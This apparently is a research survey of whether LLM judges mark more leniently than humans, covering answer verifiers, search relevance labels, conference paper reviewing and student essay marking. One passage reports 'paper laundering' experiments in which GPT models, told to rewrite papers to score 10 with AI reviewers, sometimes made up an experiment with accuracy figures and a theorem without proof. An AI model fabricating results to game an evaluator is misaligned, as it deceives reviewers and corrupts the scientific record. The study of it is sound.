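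The official solutions brought the models' marks closer to the humans'. The false solutions moved the marks further away, but the models still ranked the answers in much the same order as the humans did. If the models had only compared each answer with the false solution, answers with the same mistake would have ranked highest. So the models were probably also using their own knowledge of physics.

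Short factual answers may give a judge less evidence to work with. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct name in a reference answer with a wrong one and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted the judge's prior knowledge.

In Yeadon and colleagues' other tasks, models working without an answer key weren't always lenient. They marked 55 scripts, each containing five physics essays, more harshly than the human markers did, and their marks varied more. Marking guidance didn't help them rank the scripts as the humans had. Showing them examples of marked essays brought their average mark close to the human average, but agreement on the ranking stayed near zero. On 1,400 elements of scientific plots, however, the same models ranked the work much as humans did and gave similar marks across the whole range.

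### Relevance labels in search

Researchers who test search engines need passages labelled for their relevance to a query. Trained assessors used to do this, and LLMs increasingly do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared labels from four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with human labels from two standard collections for 2019 and 2020. When the choice was relevant or not relevant, the models labelled 19 to 45 per cent of all passages too generously and 2 to 11 per cent too harshly. On a four-level scale, they overrated 45 to 67 per cent and underrated 5 to 12 per cent.

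These are shares of all passages, though, and most of the passages were irrelevant, so the models had many more chances to overrate than to underrate. The published error shares and kappa values imply that about 27 per cent of the 2019 passages and 15 per cent of the 2020 passages were relevant. With those proportions, the yes-or-no errors can be converted into rates:

| Judge | Irrelevant accepted, 2019 | Relevant rejected, 2019 | Irrelevant accepted, 2020 | Relevant rejected, 2020 |
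|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52% | 14% | 52% | 11% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 28% | 23% | 27% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 41% | 22% | 42% |

Only Gemma accepts irrelevant passages far more readily than it rejects relevant ones. Qwen leans slightly that way, Mistral is about even, and Llama clearly leans the other way. All four models still mark more passages as relevant than the human assessors did, which can distort the test of a search engine. For Llama and Mistral, this happens because irrelevant passages outnumber relevant ones, which leaves more chances to accept a passage wrongly than to reject one wrongly.

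Some of the remaining errors may come from how relevance was defined. The human assessors used four levels, and the yes-or-no version of their labels counts "related" passages as irrelevant. A model that has to choose between "relevant" and "non-relevant" could reasonably accept those passages. When Yu and colleagues let the models use all four levels and then converted the results by the same rule, overrating fell.

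Yu and colleagues also showed the models pairs of passages, one better than the other, in both orders. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. But in 24 to 45 per cent of pairs, its choice changed with the order, so the models' usual failure was to miss the difference in quality. In the yes-or-no test, the models gave their labels an average probability above 95 per cent whether the labels were right or wrong, so their confidence did not help identify errors.

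### Checking mathematics and code

Verifiers for mathematics and code differ widely in how they judge answers, and their errors matter more than most because developers use the verdicts to train other models. The table covers five of these verifiers. Three of them, AceMath-7B-RM, Llama3.1-8B-ORM and RM-Mistral-7B, are *reward models*, which are language models trained to output a score for an answer.

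| Verifier | Task | Wrong accepted | Right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM verifier | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rule-based program | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K (school word problems) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming problems) | 53.0% | 23.3% |

The MATH-500 figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey. The rest come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), for which El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues built their own test sets. For GSM8K, they used 747 correct solutions and 747 that they had made wrong by changing numbers. For APPS, they put bugs into working programs.

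The AceMath result is weaker evidence against leniency than it looks, for two reasons. First, El Mansouri and colleagues used a cut-off to turn the reward model's scores into passes and fails. A lower cut-off would have passed more right answers and more wrong ones, so the 39.2 per cent partly depends on the cut-off they chose. Second, a solution with an altered number may be easier to catch than a strong model's own mistake, which Zhou and colleagues found hard to detect. The 2.0 per cent could well be higher on natural errors.

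AceMath and the LLM verifier separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, at least on their own test sets, with a Youden's J of 0.59 for AceMath and 0.50 for the LLM verifier. They differ mainly in how their errors split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

Rule-based programs, which compare a final answer with the key, err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Cai and colleagues describe a program that rejects 12/36 because the key lists 1/3. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such programs rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average across several mathematical datasets, and that the share rose as the model writing the answers became stronger. Stronger models were therefore harder to grade in both settings, with LLM judges accepting more of their wrong answers and rule-based programs rejecting more of their correct ones.

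*TinyV* (2025) looked at answers that one widely used program had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The program had usually rejected these because of differences in language, format or notation. Two LLMs rechecked the rejected answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. Requiring agreement makes an overestimate less likely, but the figure could still be too high if LLMs tend to pass wrong answers.

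A verifier that is a program can still be lenient. Ordinary software tests run the code on a few examples and can pass a faulty program if none of them exposes the fault. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a language model. The reward models in the table support this. All three are language models trained to score answers, yet AceMath rejects far more right answers than it accepts wrong ones, while RM-Mistral accepts more than half of the wrong programs it scores.

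## Do LLMs give research papers higher scores than human reviewers do?

Most of the LLMs tested as paper reviewers give higher scores than human reviewers do, typically by one to three and a half points on a ten-point scale. Two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are exceptions. The gap is widest on weak papers. Human reviewers who get help from an LLM give only slightly higher scores than those who don't, and some of that difference may come from the kind of reviewer who asks for help.

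Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, especially ICLR, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers there disagree a lot. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of only 0.18 between two reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2026 paper. Averages over many papers are still useful because chance disagreements largely cancel out.

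### Reviews written entirely by a model

Fichtl and colleagues gave three models 50 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026. They downloaded the papers before revised versions appeared, so the models read the same text as the human reviewers. Many comparisons do not ensure this. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out that studies based on accepted papers compare an LLM's review with human reviews of an earlier version. Authors fix some of the problems that reviewers raise, so even a fair model should score the later version somewhat higher.

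| Reviewer | Average score | 21 accepted papers | 29 rejected papers | Correlation with average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | −0.01 |

GPT-5's leniency is mostly a uniform upward shift in scores. Subtracting 2.5 points would put the accepted papers at 4.8 and the rejected ones at 3.9, fairly close to the human averages. The gap between the two groups would still be only about 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 in the human scores. That comparison favours the humans, though, because their scores helped to decide which papers were accepted.

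A worse problem with Llama 4 and Qwen3 is that their scores contain almost no information about which papers are better. Llama 4 gave almost every paper an 8, and Qwen3 did little more to distinguish between papers.

The wording of the reviews shows a similar bias, but less clearly. Llama 4 used phrases like "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" extremely often. GPT-5 used them in 32 per cent of its 50 reviews and Qwen3 in 42 per cent of its 50, compared with 23 per cent of human reviews. But GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454, so GPT-5 probably used this kind of praise less often per word than human reviewers did.

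GPT-5's generous scores seem to come from difficulty turning a list of weaknesses into a number, rather than from missing problems that a human would see. Fichtl and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.5, to list the weaknesses in every review and match them across reviews. GPT-5's reviews covered 46 per cent of the human reviewers' concerns that GPT-5.5 classed as essential, compared with 26 per cent for Qwen3 and 22 per cent for Llama 4. After an adjustment for length, GPT-5 covered about as many of the human reviewers' concerns as another human reviewer did.

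*When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, an earlier and larger study, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference. To prevent inflation, the prompt told the model to be critical and included, for each possible score, a reference paper that had received that score from all of its human reviewers. The model was told to give a score only if the new paper was better than the reference for that score. GPT-5-mini still averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the humans. On ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, it scored 2.48 points higher than the humans, and on those with an average of 7.5 it scored 0.34 lower. Regression to the mean explains some of this pattern, but it doesn't explain why the model's overall average was more than a point higher.

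In that study, GPT-5-mini's scores would have let in 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. This is the study's most striking figure, but also its least reliable. The researchers set the cut-off at 5 because at least 95 per cent of the papers accepted as posters had averaged 5 or more from human reviewers. But Sharma and colleagues treat a 5 at ICLR as a vote to reject. The model could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a paper failed only if it got a 1 or a 3. Many of the rejected papers may well have had human averages above 5 too.

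Changing the instructions moved the scores a great deal:

| Instructions to GPT-5-mini | Papers scored 3 | Papers scored 5 | Papers scored 6 | Papers scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| No reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Told to be a "tough evaluator" | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

These shares imply averages of about 6.8, 7.3 and 5.8. The "tough evaluator" instruction removed a lot of the inflation, but mainly by turning 8s into 6s, so nearly three-quarters of the papers got the same score.

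The papers had been public for years when GPT-5-mini reviewed them, so it may have seen them and their human reviews in training. The researchers asked the model whether it had and dropped any review where it answered yes, but such answers aren't very reliable. Still, remembering the human reviews should have moved its scores closer to the human ones, so this probably didn't cause the inflation.

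### Newer models

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three more recent models on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third of the papers were rejected, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were accepted as orals, the small group chosen for talks. The table gives the median score in each group.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
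|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini gave significantly higher scores than the human reviewers did to rejected papers, posters and orals. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave orals lower scores than the humans did, but their scores for rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from the humans' scores.

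Regression to the mean may explain part of the models' apparent harshness on orals. It should also have pushed their scores for rejected papers above the human scores, but GPT-5.4 and Claude did not score those papers higher than humans did. The PDFs showed the conference's decisions until the researchers removed them, so the models were probably reading revised versions, which should have raised their scores further. GPT-5.4 and Claude therefore seem unlikely to be lenient on weak papers. However, none of the three models could tell posters from orals.

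*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports a similar split between models. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers from three past conferences between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers did, and most other models also gave higher scores than the humans. GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers from 2023 and 2025 about half a point lower than the human reviewers did.

The results so far can be put side by side:

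| Model | Papers | Difference from human average | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | ICLR 2026 | +3.6 | Fichtl and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | ICLR 2026 | +3.6 | Fichtl and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | ICLR 2026 | +3.0 | Baumann and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | ICLR 2026 | +2.5 | Fichtl and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ICLR 2026 | +1.8 | Baumann and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ICLR 2025 | +1.8 | *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* |
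| GPT-5-mini | ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2022 | +1.2 | *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* |
| GPT-5.4 | ICLR 2025 | −0.5 | *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* |

OpenAI may have fixed the problem between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but each study used its own prompt, and prompts affect scores. GPT-5 was the harshest of the three LLM reviewers at Agents4Science, but it was 2.5 points too generous in Fichtl and colleagues' test. Baumann and colleagues adapted the Agents4Science prompt for ICLR, and GPT-5.1 still averaged 7.3, even though the prompt told it to keep "incredibly high standards". Gemini is more consistent, since different versions of it were generous at Agents4Science, in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, and in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's test. None of these models is now its developer's newest, so anyone who plans to use a current one would have to test it with the prompt they intend to use.

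Baumann and colleagues also compared their two models' scores with those of individual human reviewers on 60 papers. The correlation was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude. Both are weak, as they note, but two human reviewers of the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14. GPT-5.1 therefore ranked papers about as much like a human reviewer as another human did, though its scores were three points higher. The two models agreed much more with each other, at 0.49, so adding a second LLM reviewer would do less to cancel out errors than adding a second person.

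### Do LLM reviewers favour LLM-written papers?

The best-known evidence that LLMs give research papers higher scores than human reviewers do is the simulation in *LLM-REVal*. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had a system built on DeepSeek's models write papers from the same keywords. Another DeepSeek-based system played the reviewers, the authors answering them and the area chair who sums up. The LLM-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human ones 5.94. Because the pass mark was 6, this small difference let in 78 per cent of the LLM-written papers and 49 per cent of the human ones. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 acted as reviewers.

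A higher score is a bias only if the papers aren't better, and there is good reason to think these weren't. To save time, the writing system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and reported those predictions. The reviewing system couldn't check the numbers, and invented results can easily be made tidy. Some of the extra 0.28 points may therefore have come from convenient findings rather than an LLM's style of writing.

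A second experiment isolates style better. An LLM rephrased human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, in a way meant to preserve their content. After it had rewritten 40 per cent of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. If the content did stay the same, the change in wording alone caused the increase.

The same reviewers were harsh on some human papers. Scores fell as human-written abstracts used more words about risk, bias or other negative topics. A few such papers still hadn't passed after five rounds of revision, although ICLR's real reviewers had given them middling scores and accepted one. In the LLM-written papers, which framed these topics more positively, scores rose with the number of such words. These are correlations in a small set of papers, but they suggest that an upbeat tone helps a paper's score.

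Baumann and colleagues tested how easily an author could exploit such preferences. They took 60 random ICLR 2026 papers and got an AI review of each. They then gave each paper and its review to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 and told the model to rewrite the paper so that it would score 10. No one ran new experiments or checked the result, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering". An AI reviewer then scored the new version. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

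The researchers argue that the gain comes from style, but some of it may come from invented content. On average, the rewriting model added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", to each paper and removed 29. It also added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "robust", and removed 23. But the model was working from a list of the reviewer's complaints, and it sometimes answered them by making things up. When the researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found one with a made-up experiment, including accuracy figures, and another with a new theorem and no proof. A reviewer that raises its score for such additions is failing to detect fabrication, which is a more serious fault than favoring a certain style.

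Some of the improvement could also be real. In *LLM-REVal*, revising low-scoring papers in response to LLM reviews raised their scores by 0.30 to 0.36 points. Human annotators checked 174 criticisms that a rewrite could have addressed in the LLM-written papers, and found improvements on 81. The revised papers had been selected for their low scores, so a second reading would probably have raised the average somewhat even without changes. Baumann and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing their papers at random, but they relied on word counts and their own reading rather than new scores from human reviewers.

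GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for rewritten papers more than Claude did, which fits self-preference because both rewriting models were GPT models. But a gain of 0.45 is small next to GPT-5.1's three-point offset on the original papers, so a preference for LLM-like text can explain only a little of the leniency.

### Human reviewers who use LLMs

In practice, models usually assist a human reviewer rather than score papers alone. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2024. When an assisted and an unassisted review of the same paper gave different scores, the assisted review gave the higher one 53.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no difference. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely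 to be accepted if they had received an assisted review.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use an LLM may be busier, less experienced or less sure of the subject, and might score more generously even without one. The 53.4 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the LLM raised the scores.

Sharma and colleagues asked whether these reviewers are especially kind to papers that also had help from an LLM. They collected more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. To detect LLM text, they relied on the fact that LLMs use some words much more often than people do. They estimated what mixture of sample human and LLM writing would best account for each text's word frequencies, and counted the text as LLM-aided if the LLM share was above 15 per cent. By this measure, 27 per cent of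 reviews and 3 per cent of papers at the latest ICLR in their data were LLM-aided. The samples of LLM writing came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may miss text from other models.

The raw averages for ICLR 2024 and 2025 look like favouritism:

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

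LLM-aided reviewers gave higher scores to both LLM-aided papers and other papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-aided papers. Adjusting for subject area barely changed this difference.

These averages come from different papers, however. Sharma and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one LLM-aided review and one human review. The LLM-aided reviews scored LLM-aided papers 0.34 points higher than the human reviews did, and human papers 0.24 points higher. The extra leniency toward LLM-aided papers was therefore 0.10 points, down from 0.38, and was no longer statistically significant.

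The last step was the comparison by held-out human score described earlier. Scores in LLM-aided reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points too high, but only for the weakest papers. Within each quality group, the paired comparison found no clear extra leniency toward LLM-aided papers.

The mix of papers explains the difference. In the data that Sharma and colleagues sorted, 52 per cent of the LLM-aided papers were in the weakest group, compared with about 28 per cent of the human-written ones. If LLM-aided reviews are 0.45 points more lenient toward weak papers than toward other papers, whether or not the papers were LLM-aided, the mix alone creates a gap of 0.45 × (0.52 − 0.28), or about 0.11 points. That is close to the 0.10 that remained in the paired comparison.

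Some favouritism remained in a separate regression, where LLM-aided reviewers gave LLM-aided papers of middling quality about half a point extra, a statistically significant difference. The paired comparison showed nothing similar, and each of the two middle groups had only about 65 LLM-aided papers. Neither method showed any favouritism among accepted papers.

Leniency on weak papers makes reviews somewhat less useful. Sharma and colleagues found that the scores in human reviews agreed with the final decision 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.8 per cent for LLM-aided reviews. Among papers with a held-out score of 5, nearly 92 per cent of the LLM-aided reviews that disagreed with the decision had recommended a paper that the conference rejected.

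To see how much of this comes from the model, Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. It gave almost all of them a 6 or 7, regardless of quality. On a sample from ICLR 2025, it scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers did, and LLM-aided papers 2.2 points higher. Here too, the larger gap for LLM-aided papers need not mean favouritism, because a reviewer that gives everything 6.5 will seem to favour any group that others score low. Among accepted papers, where the human scores for both groups were similar, GPT-4o scored each group about 0.7 points higher than the human reviewers did.

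GPT-4o inflated scores several times as much as human reviewers who used LLMs did. These reviewers apparently kept much of their own judgement, lowered the model's suggested score, or used the model only for the writing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews. The severe compression may therefore not carry over to later models.

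### When the model reads reviews instead of papers

GPT-4o was much harsher when it did the job of an area chair, who at ICLR reads a paper's reviews and writes a *meta-review* recommending acceptance or rejection. Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews and scores for 230 papers and asked it to write the meta-reviews. It accepted 44 papers (19.1 per cent), while the human chairs had accepted 107 (46.5 per cent). GPT-4o accepted far too few papers, though the conference had accepted all 44 that it picked.

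The same model therefore gave nearly every paper a passing score as a reviewer but rejected most of them as a chair. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may have applied the scale too literally, rather than as people use it in practice. At ICLR, for example, an 8 means only "accept", but reviewers regard it as a very good score. The model may also tend to agree with whatever it reads, which would make it lenient after reading a paper, which presents the work favorably, and harsh after reading reviews that list the paper's faults. No one has tested this second explanation on these data.

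Among papers with similar scores, the odds of an acceptance recommendation were about 24 per cent higher in meta-reviews with signs of LLM help than in human ones. If the chairs who used an LLM had copied GPT-4o's verdicts, they would have accepted fewer papers, so most of them were probably making the decision themselves.

### AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed all the reviews from the next ICLR with a detector from Pangram, a company that sells such tools. The detector labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Scores rose with the amount of AI text in a review. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports average scores of about 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones.

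Emi concludes that reviewers were using LLMs to judge papers as well as to write the reviews, because help with wording alone would not change a reviewer's score. The gap seems too small for this to be the general explanation. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored papers from the same conference 2.5 points above the human reviewers, and the other two models scored them even higher. If most of these reviewers had copied a score like that along with the text, their average would have been nearer 7 than 4.4. Either they usually chose the score themselves or they used a stricter model or prompt.

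Sources disagree on whether LLM reviewers are more lenient or harsher than human ones. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, reports that earlier analyses by community members had suggested AI-generated reviews were harsher. The post doesn't name those analyses, so it is hard to tell what they measured. It also describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram's detector labelled as fully AI-generated. One case is weak evidence about the average, but it shows that model-written reviews can come with low scores.

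With this many reviews, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 0.3 points, but confounding could, because Emi compared averages across the whole conference and not reviews of the same paper. If reviewers who rely on AI were assigned slightly better papers, or score more generously anyway, the gap would appear even if AI had no effect on their scores.

Detector error is a smaller worry. The detector labelled none of the reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated, and NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Reviews that a person wrote and an LLM then polished are harder to classify. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled such reviews as written by an LLM. If that happened here, the AI-generated group includes many human judgements,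 and the gap for reviews in which a model made the judgement would be larger than 0.3.

Emi also found that papers with more AI text got lower scores, and presents this as the opposite of earlier findings that LLMs prefer their own writing. But most of the reviewers were people, so the scores mainly reflect human judgments and don't really test what LLMs prefer. The low scores fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that LLM-aided papers are more common among weak submissions.

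### A randomized experiment

Deciding at random who may use an LLM deals with confounding. The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, did this for some of their papers and reviewers. One policy banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores or acceptance rates. The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the other policy, and the acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent. Reviews were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer when reviewers could use an LLM.

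This is the best evidence that light help with reading and writing doesn't make reviewers noticeably more generous. It also makes self-selection a more plausible explanation for some of the gaps at ICLR. But the experiment compared two policies rather than two ways of reviewing, and many reviewers ignored the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, compared with 91.5 per cent of those with permission. Pangram's detector found a smaller difference, classifying 52 per cent of reviews as fully human-written under the ban and 37 per cent under the looser policy. A smaller difference in actual use would make any effect on scores harder to detect.

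The experiment also can't show what would happen if reviewers let the model decide, because neither policy allowed that. More than a third of reviewers under the looser policy did, however, report at least one forbidden use.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, a general AI conference, went further and produced official AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference received a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, including a correctness check in which it could run code, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation, so score inflation could not occur in the AI reviews.

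A survey of authors, reviewers and chairs drew 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Respondents used a scale from −2 to 2 and rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions.

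These answers don't show whether the reviews were lenient. Respondents judged whether the reviews were thorough, accurate and useful, and a review can be all three while making a weak paper sound better than it is. Respondents also chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than the reviewers and chairs did, which could mean the reviews helped them or were more lenient.

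The survey's closest measure of leniency was a question about missed problems. Among reviewers and chairs, 49.4 per cent agreed that the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0 per cent disagreed. But 46.6 per cent agreed that it had found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching. Human reviewers also miss a lot. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews pointed out a planted flaw.

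The survey suggests that the AI reviews had limited influence on human judgements. Of the reviewers and chairs, 13.8 per cent reported that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, although people don't always notice what has influenced them. Biswas and colleagues did not report whether those views became more or less favourable.

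## Do LLMs mark student work more generously than teachers?

LLMs give student work higher average marks than teachers do in some studies and lower ones in others. More consistently, they mark weak essays too high and strong essays too low. This pattern explains much of the disagreement between studies, but not why a particular model's average is high or low, or why LLMs tend to be stricter about spelling and grammar than about content.

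### Generous averages

In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2025), Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues had 37 German teachers score 20 stories by pupils in Years 7 and 8 from 1 to 6, on nine criteria and overall. Each story got three to seven ratings, which is an unusually good baseline for such a small sample. The teachers' overall scores averaged 3.65, compared with 4.34 for GPT-4o, 4.41 for OpenAI's o1 and 4.60 for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 3's average of 3.55 was close to the teachers', but this means little because its ten scores for the same story agreed no better than chance, and its average scores for each story barely correlated with the teachers' scores.

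In Kay and colleagues' study of bioscience essays, the marks were also generous on the whole, but whether GPT-5.1 Instant marked above or below the human average of 66.1 depended on how it received the essays. It averaged 3.6 marks below when given only the rubric and one essay, and 7.3 above when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. Kay and colleagues speculate that the marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, though they didn't analyse the order. The model, rubric and essays were the same, so the difference of nearly 11 marks came from whether the essays shared a chat, which many teachers would decide without thinking about it.

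The largest gap for a single essay was 40 marks, on the organisation criterion. The model's overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it.

### Harsh averages

Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, found that GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama generally scored essays lower than human raters did, and that GPT-3.5 was the harsher of the two. They used two sets of American school essays from ASAP, a public collection scored by two human raters. The raters tended to reward longer essays with more linking words, regardless of spelling, while the models took spelling mistakes into account.

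Two years later, *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on the same two sets and on essays by undergraduates learning English. Most of the models marked one ASAP set harshly, and results were mixed on the other essays. The researchers read the essays on which the models and human graders disagreed most, and found that the models had marked short, thin answers generously when they addressed the question and well-developed essays harshly when they contained small language errors.

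Larger tests also found harsh marking. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections, and every model averaged below the human scores on every collection. Most of Sunkavalli's judges were harsh on Brazilian essays, and the judges were harsher on English ones. All 11 averaged below the two trained raters on all four English essay sets, by 1 to 42 per cent of the scale.

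These results are not fully independent. Sunkavalli's English essays also come from ASAP, and Kucia and colleagues' largest collection is its successor, ASAP 2.0. If the ASAP raters were unusually lenient or inclined to reward length, LLMs would look harsh in several of these studies for the same reason.

### Newer models

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) report the detailed results of the OPRAISE project, which covered psychology assignments at three UK universities, in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all gave lower average marks than the human markers at each university, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks out of 100. The models' marks also clustered in the middle. Corsi and colleagues note that Lundgren (2024) found the same pattern in ChatGPT's marks.

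Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. Twelve models gave lower average scores than the human raters, and six gave higher ones. Even closely related models differed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average was almost the same as the raters', while the larger V4-Pro was 0.28 points more generous on a six-point scale. Rangel and Davalos conclude that earlier reports of harsh or lenient marking describe particular models rather than LLMs in general.

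The table lists these studies alongside Wetzler and colleagues' study of psychology essays and *Comparing English Essay Scoring* (2026), which used English learners' essays from a Cambridge collection. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Study | Work and scale | Human marks | Models | Offset | Spread of the models' marks | Agreement |
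|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetzler and colleagues | 186 psychology essays | Eight instructors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Positive for GPT-3.5, smaller for GPT-4o | Too high on weak work, too low on strong | – |
| Kay and colleagues | 50 bioscience essays, 0–100 | One academic per essay | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | −3.6 to +7.3 | Standard deviation 1.5 to 4.5 marks smaller | Gaps of −24 to +21 on single essays |
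| Seßler and colleagues | 20 German school stories, 1–6 | 37 teachers | Five, including GPT-4o and o1 | −0.10 to +0.95 | 48% to 94% of the teachers' | Correlation 0.09 to 0.74 |
| *Comparing English Essay Scoring* | 1,244 essays by learners of English | Human raters | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 12B | – | Largest gaps at the extremes | Correlation 0.58 for GPT-4o |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Two sets of US school essays | Two raters | GPT-3.5, Llama | Negative | – | Weak correlation |
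| Mathew and colleagues | 5,269 essays, three scales | One or two raters | Six GPT and Llama models | Varies with the essay set | Narrower | Weighted kappa 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Kucia and colleagues | 39,697 essays, 1–5 or 1–6 | One consensus score | Five open-weight models | −1.57 to −0.05 | Narrower on nearly every criterion | Weighted kappa 0.07 to 0.60 |
| Sunkavalli | 1,400 US school essays, four scales | Two trained raters | 11 models | −42% to −1% of the scale | Compressed on two of four sets | Correlation 0.51 to 0.69 for the best model |
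| Corsi and colleagues | 761 psychology assignments, 0–100 | One moderated mark | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | −4.2 to −0.8 | 46% to 83% of the humans' | Rank correlation 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Rangel and Davalos | 1,000 US school essays, 1–6 | Human raters | 18 open-weight models | −0.49 to +0.28 | 62% of the humans' for the median model | Weighted kappa 0.27 to 0.60 |

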